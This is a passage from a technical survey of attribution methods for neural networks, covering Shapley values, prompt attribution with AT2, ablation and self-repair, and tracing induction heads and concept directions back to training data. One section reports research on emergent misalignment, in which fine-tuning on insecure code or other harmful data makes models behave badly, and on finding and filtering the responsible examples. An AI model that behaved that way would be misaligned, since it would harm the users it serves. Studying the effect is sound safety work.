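Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not bad" as 1, "not" alone as −1, "bad" alone as −3 and an empty text as 0. Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, and adding it second changes it by +4, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.5. For "bad" the changes are −3 and +2, which gives −0.5. The two Shapley values add up to 1, the total change from the empty text to the full phrase. The leave-one-out effects are +4 for "not" and +2 for "bad", which add up to 6.

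Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a version of the Shapley value for input features, in 2017. Ghorbani and Zou followed with Data Shapley in 2019 and Neuron Shapley in 2020. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets, and for data each output requires a training run. To approximate Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the training examples and stop partway through each one. KNN Shapley avoids retraining by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For neurons, Ghorbani and Zou use a bandit algorithm that devotes most of the ablations to neurons that might have large values.

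Shapley values divide credit in a principled way, but they can predict poorly. In the example, they sum to −0.5 for "bad" alone, when the true score is −3. Butler and colleagues cite tests on language models in which SHAP had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output, and a LASSO did significantly better.

### AT2: one scoring function for many prompts

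The linear methods above fit new scores for every target. For prompts, AT2 (Attribution with Attention) from Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learns one scoring function and reuses it across targets.

AT2 relies on attention weights, which a language model computes anyway. They record how strongly each head attends to each earlier word. Averaging them over all heads gives good attribution scores for some models and bad ones for others, because many heads attend to words that have little to do with the answer. AT2 instead learns a coefficient θ for each head:

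score of a sentence = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to the sentence while the model writes the answer).

Suppose a model has two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0.1. The first head gives sentence A an attention of 0.3 and sentence B 0.05, while the second gives A 0 and B 0.8. AT2 scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.18, whereas a plain average of the two heads' attention would rank B first.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues:

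1. Took 2,000 prompts and the model's answer to each.
2. Hid a random half or so of the text 32 times per prompt, and recorded the probability of the original answer each time.
3. Adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores correlated as strongly as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log-odds.

This takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as fitting 2,000 answers separately with 32 passes each. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

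On Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as separate regressions that used many ablations per answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 could also trace a reasoning model's answers back to its written reasoning. When a question came with mostly irrelevant passages, keeping only those that AT2 scored highest improved the answers.

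A head's coefficient in AT2 isn't a component attribution score. It measures how well the head's attention predicts the influence of text, not what would happen if you ablated the head. (The nearest equivalent for training data is AirRep, the text encoder trained to predict influence.)

### Ordinary networks and damaged ones

Training a network on half of CIFAR-10 produces an ordinary network trained on less data, but setting a tenth of a trained network's filters to zero puts it in a state it was never trained in.

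The real equivalent of leaving out a training image would be training a network without a certain filter. Other filters would probably learn to detect the same pattern, so leaving it out might have almost no effect. A high component score therefore shows that this network depends on the filter, but not that a network needs such a filter to recognize a husky.

Researchers can reduce the disruption. When Butler and colleagues zeroed attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer, doubling it if half the heads were zeroed. But this makes a head's effect depend on how many others in its layer remain, which may explain some of the interactions they found within layers.

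Hiding part of an input causes a similar problem. A photo with a gray square over the husky's face is unlike the training photos, so the square itself may change the margin. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most feature scores are relative to a chosen reference and measure causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The problem is smaller for prompts, since an article with a few sentences missing is usually still ordinary text.

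### Why 0.99 and 0.74 aren't comparable

Ilyas and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and true margins. Shah and colleagues report 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the effects of training images add up far better than those of filters.

The 0.99 correlation is calculated from averages over 100 networks, with easy and hard images pooled together. COAR's figures are for a single network, and each is an average of correlations calculated separately for each image.

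The closest equivalent for datamodels is the earlier image-by-image estimate of roughly 0.67, corrected for seed noise. On that basis, adding up scores works about equally well for training images and filters. The comparison is loose, because the 0.67 comes from rank correlations, uses only a third of the available networks, and is based on runs that left out half of the training images, whereas the component runs switched off a tenth of the filters.

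MAGIC may be a better comparison because, like COAR, it predicts the output of one specific network. Its rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was above 0.9 with 1% of the training images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. COAR's 0.74 was measured with 10% of the filters ablated.

Averaging data attributions over random seeds gives a statement about the whole learning algorithm, since training image 17 is the same image for every network. The same averaging doesn't work for component attributions because filter 17 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another.

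### Compensation after ablation

Removing a training image changes every later update, so the network can learn different things from the remaining images. Sometimes the later data changes too. If a robot learns from its own attempts, deleting one would change how it behaves and therefore what it experiences next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that disagreements in this area are usually about which counterfactual researchers are studying, not how well they estimate it. Researchers have to specify, for example, whether the later data stays as recorded or the model collects it again.

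Ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged but involves a similar choice. You can hold the later components at their original outputs, which gives the direct effect, or let them respond, which gives the total effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's effect in a language model with seven billion parameters, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They first calculated how much each layer's output contributed directly to the logit of the model's answer (the direct effect). Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it.

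This happened because later layers compensated. In the examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, and some of the MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models also compensate when a single attention head is ablated, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and was sometimes larger than the head's direct effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

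Some of this compensation, possibly 30%, doesn't involve a backup component. Before computing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no attention or MLP layers follow the head, the logit changes by

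(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale cancels more than half of the head's effect.

The result depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of words where its direct effect was largest. S fell for 91% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and for all of these words when they set the output to zero.

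Ablating an attention head and its backup gives results like those from removing two near-duplicate training images. Linear scores fit such pairs worse for components than for data because component ablations leave more of the units on. By the earlier calculation for duplicates, a linear fit fails to explain 33% of the variance when half of the units are on, as in the datamodel, and 82% when 90% are on, as in COAR's runs on the ResNet-18.

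### Should researchers study them together?

Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to features, data and components differs mainly in perspective rather than technique, so researchers should study the three together. They also point to ideas that recur in all three. For example, averaging over random variation makes scores more reliable. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image, and TRAK averages over several networks.

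Zhang and colleagues respond to several objections to a shared view of the three fields. One is that the fields have different aims and have done well separately. For instance, researchers who study data attribution may want to compare it with other ways of selecting data, while those who study components may care more about pruning. Zhang and colleagues agree that such comparisons are easier within a field, but think a shared view would still suggest new research. Another objection is that some methods don't fit the paper's categories of perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They accept this too, but answer that the categories cover most of the representative methods.

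Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) offer a third view, that each research community gives attribution its own meaning. Zhang and colleagues consider this compatible with their position. That conclusion seems hasty, because methods can share a technique while measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues put influence functions and Integrated Hessians in the same row of their table because both use second derivatives. But influence functions use them to estimate how the weights would shift after retraining, while Integrated Hessians uses them to measure how two input features interact.

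The practical case for unification is stronger. COAR is adapted from datamodels, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues test prompt attribution with the LDS, which Park and colleagues designed for training data. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to find interactions, works on all three kinds of unit. It relies on important interactions being built from smaller ones, which the researchers checked only for input features. On two tasks, when they dropped one member from an important interaction, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time on average.

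ProxySPEX predicted the effects of hiding parts of an input about 15% to 25% better than a LASSO, and its results on attention heads led to better pruning. For training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks from Ilyas and colleagues. They found near-duplicate images whose effects overlapped, and images from different classes that seemed to shape a prediction together. But they show these interactions only as pictures and don't test whether they improve predictions, so the training-data result is the weakest of the three.

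Accounting for interactions can also correct a misleading explanation. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem with one clearly correct answer, which GPT-4o mini gave only 8% of the time. SHAP gave the highest scores to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, found a joint effect of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words almost eliminated the mistakes.

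Zhang and colleagues see the empty cells in their table as opportunities. There are three:

- **Other game-theoretic scores for components.** This is partly a matter of labels. An ordinary linear regression already estimates Banzhaf values if each component is on or off with equal probability. Butler and colleagues also give formulas for converting ProxySPEX's results into Banzhaf values, so their experiments on attention heads already contain the necessary information.
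- **Second derivatives for components.** These could estimate how strongly two heads interact without ablating every pair. But derivatives describe small changes to an intact network, and might miss a backup that matters only once the original head is gone.
- **Learned masks for training data.** A mask gives each unit an adjustable weight and learns the weights by gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues doubt this would work for data, because it would mean learning a weight for every training example along with the model. REPLAY makes it less implausible, since one backward pass through training gives the derivative for every example's weight. Each update to the mask would still take several times as much compute as training the model.

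## Tracing internal components back to training data

Component attribution can show which attention heads a prediction depends on, but not which training data produced those heads. To find that out, you can apply data attribution to a head itself. You measure something about the head, rather than the model's output on a target example, and estimate how that measurement depends on the weight of each training example.

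*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) was an early attempt to trace concepts in a network's hidden layers back to training data. It found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

### The derivative of a measurement

Let m(θ) be any differentiable measurement of a component, such as how much attention a head pays to the previous word. The influence function from earlier works for m too, with ∇m in place of the gradient of the output:

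dm/dwᵢ ≈ −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ),

where wᵢ is the weight on training example i. A positive value means that more training on the example should increase m.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses this formula but includes only the component's own weights. Suppose a head has two weights, ∇m is (2, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. A text whose loss gradient is (−4, 0) scores +2, so training on it strengthens the head's behavior. A text whose gradient is (0, 1) scores −1, so training on it weakens that behavior.

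This restriction saves a lot of computation, but the score misses indirect effects. A text might change an earlier head that this one depends on and still score zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that adding up influence along every path through the network would make it hard to tell which head a text had affected.

### When induction heads form

An induction head is an attention head that copies a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later says "Marie", the head attends to the word that followed "Marie" the first time and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. It works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends to the word just before the current one.

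Induction heads form quite suddenly during training. Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of head in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters:

1. Train each model from scratch with Pythia's published settings, saving frequent checkpoints, and find the period in which the head forms.
2. Score every training sequence from that period. For an induction head, m is how much the head adds to the score of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat themselves. For a previous-token head, it is the average attention to the previous token.
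3. Retrain the model, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences or inserting extra copies of them.
4. Compare the results with removing or inserting the same number of random sequences.

These are the sample sizes for induction heads:

| Model (parameters) | Training steps | Sequences scored | Sequences repeated | Sequences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
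| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

At every size, removing the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Random removals and insertions had little effect. The same was true of previous-token heads.

Because these results come from retraining, they are good evidence that the selected data affects how quickly the heads form. But Chen and colleagues also call the removed sequences necessary, which is too strong. The models trained without them eventually reached similar scores, and induction heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences during part of the formation period. Each comparison also kept Pythia's original seed and data order, so the results don't show how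 much the effect varies between seeds.

### The role of repetitive text

Many of the highest-scoring sequences look like junk. They include LaTeX, computer code, database rows, XML files that repeat the same tags, and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Repeated short phrases don't fully explain the result. The researchers inserted other text that had the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and matched the selected sequences on properties such as entropy and subject area, but it had a smaller effect than the selected sequences.

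They also tested whether the patterns work without the original text. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe the structure of the top 2,000 sequences from the smallest model, which gave about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs to generate new text with those patterns, and the researchers inserted this text into training. The induction score below is the head's average attention to the token it should copy, and it is about 0.1 before the head forms.

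| Model (parameters) | Synthetic sequences inserted | Score, ordinary training | Score, with synthetic text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

The gains are modest but consistent. This table compares synthetic text with ordinary training, not with random insertions, so extra training might explain part of the gains. It probably explains little in the largest model, where 10,000 sequences are only about ten training steps.

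Patterns taken from the 160-million-parameter model itself raised its score by 2.6%, compared with 9.8% for patterns from the smallest model. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the same kinds of text drive induction heads at every size. That may be right, but the difference could also be noise.

In the smallest model, the sequences selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the other induction heads. The effects were less predictable in the 160-million-parameter model. After an intervention, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, much as later layers compensate when an earlier layer is ablated.

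The evidence is weaker for larger models. Chen and colleagues scored training data for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, using 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively, but didn't retrain the models. The highest-scoring sequences contained plausible patterns, such as repeated phrase templates and tables of months, but this doesn't show that the sequences influenced the heads.

### Learning from context

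In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Chen and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. A more negative number means the model benefits more from context.

This ability changed along with the induction heads. Removing the high-scoring sequences made it worse, and repeating them improved it. The researchers describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

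Retraining shows that the data changed both, but not that one change caused the other. Repetitive text might also teach other parts of the model to use context, and Chen and colleagues accept that such confounders are possible. A better test would be to ablate the induction heads in the model trained on extra repetitive text and check whether its advantage disappears. They did ablate the heads on a synthetic copying task, where the damage closely followed the induction score, and they cite earlier work in which ablating induction heads impaired learning from a few examples in the prompt. Together, these results make their interpretation likely.

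The extra data didn't noticeably affect general language modeling or factual recall.

### Attributing a direction instead of a test example

The measurement can also be a direction in the model's activations. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and some directions in that vector space correspond to recognizable concepts. You can find one with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into a small number of active features.

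Kowal, Paulo and colleagues call their method Concept Influence. If v is the direction and a(x) is the model's activation on a test input x, then

m = v · a(x).

The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function, with EK-FAC for the curvature.

Concept Influence is meant to avoid matching training data to irrelevant details of a test answer. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Among training examples grouped by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

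Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To test their scores on this effect, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful. They ranked the examples by score, retrained without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had another language model grade how "evil" the result was on a scale of 0 to 100.

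Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A small share of the examples also caused much of the harm. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of roughly 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on only its most influential part.

### Cheaper approximations

Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function. The savings come from two approximations that need no gradients:

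| Method | How it scores a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients and curvature, for a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and curvature, for v · a(x) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | v · (activation on the training answer) | 57 seconds |

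The first two times don't include estimating the curvature, so the real savings are larger.

Projection Difference simplifies Concept Influence in three ways. It leaves out the curvature, leaves out how a weight change affects different inputs differently, and replaces the loss gradient with the difference between the training answer's activation and that of the model's own answer. Vector Filter also leaves out the model's own answer. Suppose v · a is 3.0 for a training answer and 2.9 for the answer the model would have given anyway. Projection Difference gives a score of 0.1, since training on this answer would change little, while Vector Filter gives 3.0.

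Both approximations worked well when the harmful training data resembled the behavior being tested, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable when the two differed, as with a dataset of flawed math solutions, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

However, Vector Filter did best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This is encouraging for filtering fine-tuning data with little compute, though a 1.5-point difference in "evil" score is small on a 100-point scale.

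(A follow-up to Chen and colleagues' work, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), replaces the component with a symbolic model of the behavior a network has learned.)

### Influence at different stages of training

The methods described so far give each training example one score, but an example's effect can depend on when the model sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that influence can peak or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next.

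One method measures influence at a checkpoint without using the Hessian. It samples many sets of weights near the checkpoint's that still fit the data well, and records the loss on each example for each set. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, training on one should help with the other. The influence is the negative covariance of the two losses.

When a network is between two stages, some of the sampled weights belong to the old solution and the rest to the new one. If π is the share that belongs to the old solution, the switch adds

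π(1 − π) × (change in loss on example 1) × (change in loss on example 2)

to the covariance. Suppose moving to the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 2 and raises the loss on another by 1. The added term is −0.18 when π is 0.9 and −0.5 when π is 0.5, so the conflict between the examples is greatest halfway through the transition. This theory treats training as Bayesian inference, and its connection to ordinary gradient descent is still an open question.

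Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a small linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Training on the dog initially helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, but later hinders it, because the network has to learn how mammals differ from birds.

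Retraining without the dog showed a similar pattern. The researchers had chosen their sampling settings partly to match this result, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. But they also tried removing the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, at different points in training. Removing it after about 3,000 passes harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it after about 6,000 helped the most. These times matched the low and high points of the measured influence.

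In Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing brackets helped each other early in training but hindered each other later. These results are correlations between losses, and Lee and colleagues didn't retrain Pythia to check them.

One experiment intervened on the training of a transformer with three million parameters. Each intervention run multiplied the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four for 500 steps, and only the starting step varied. Without the intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Starting it at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Starting at step 2,000 changed little, and starting at step 0 or 1,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. All the runs had the same initial weights and data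 order, so the timing caused the difference, but more seeds are needed to show how general this is.

This does not conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that high-scoring sequences from early, middle or late in the formation period all promoted induction heads. They inserted all of those sequences into the same 100 steps, so they did not test the effect of when the model trained on them, which Lee and colleagues varied.

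A single score for the whole run can hide these changes. If a text raises a measurement by 0.3 early in training and lowers it by 0.3 later, its total score is zero. That is the right answer for predicting the effect of removing the text from the entire run, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it is misleading if you want to know when to include the text. MAGIC could help with that if it reported an example's contribution from each batch instead of only the sum.

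### How components respond to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a component of the model and measure how it would respond to a small shift in the training data, such as a little more computer code. They call this response a susceptibility.

To define it, let φ be the increase in the model's overall loss when only the component's weights vary, and let ΔL be the loss on the new kind of data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the derivative of the average φ with respect to the share of new data, up to a constant, and it equals

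χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is again over sampled weights near the trained ones. If φ is instead the loss on a test example and the new data is a single training example, this becomes the kind of influence function that Lee and colleagues use.

You can also compute a susceptibility for each token and subtract the head's average. A negative result means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make that token less likely, so the head seems to help predict it. A positive result suggests that the head suppresses the token.

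Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 attention heads of a transformer with three million parameters, then applied principal component analysis. All the heads responded alike in the first component, which accounted for over 95% of the variance. The second accounted for less than 2% but separated the heads that handle repeated patterns from the rest. This happened in all four training runs they examined. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the same idea to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found clusters for hundreds of patterns, from sentence endings to mathematical notation.

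These results link components to kinds of text only by correlation, because neither study changed the training data to see whether the components changed. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) provides that test by starting with a desired change in the model and calculating the change in the data that should produce it. For example, if shifting 1% of the data toward code changes a head's measurement by 0.2, then changing it by 0.1 should take a shift of 0.5%. For many components and kinds of text, the susceptibilities form a matrix, and its pseudoinverse gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the model.

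Wang and Murfet used this to reweight the training tokens of a three-million-parameter language model. Giving more weight to the tokens linked to the induction heads made the heads form sooner, and giving those tokens less weight made the heads form later or not at all.

They also trained transformers to judge strings of brackets, using data that fits two rules equally well. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so ")(" would pass. The theory predicts that training favors whichever solution leaves more freedom to vary the weights without raising the loss. The researchers therefore changed the data to reduce that freedom for the rule they didn't want. After retraining, the share of models that learned each rule shifted as intended.
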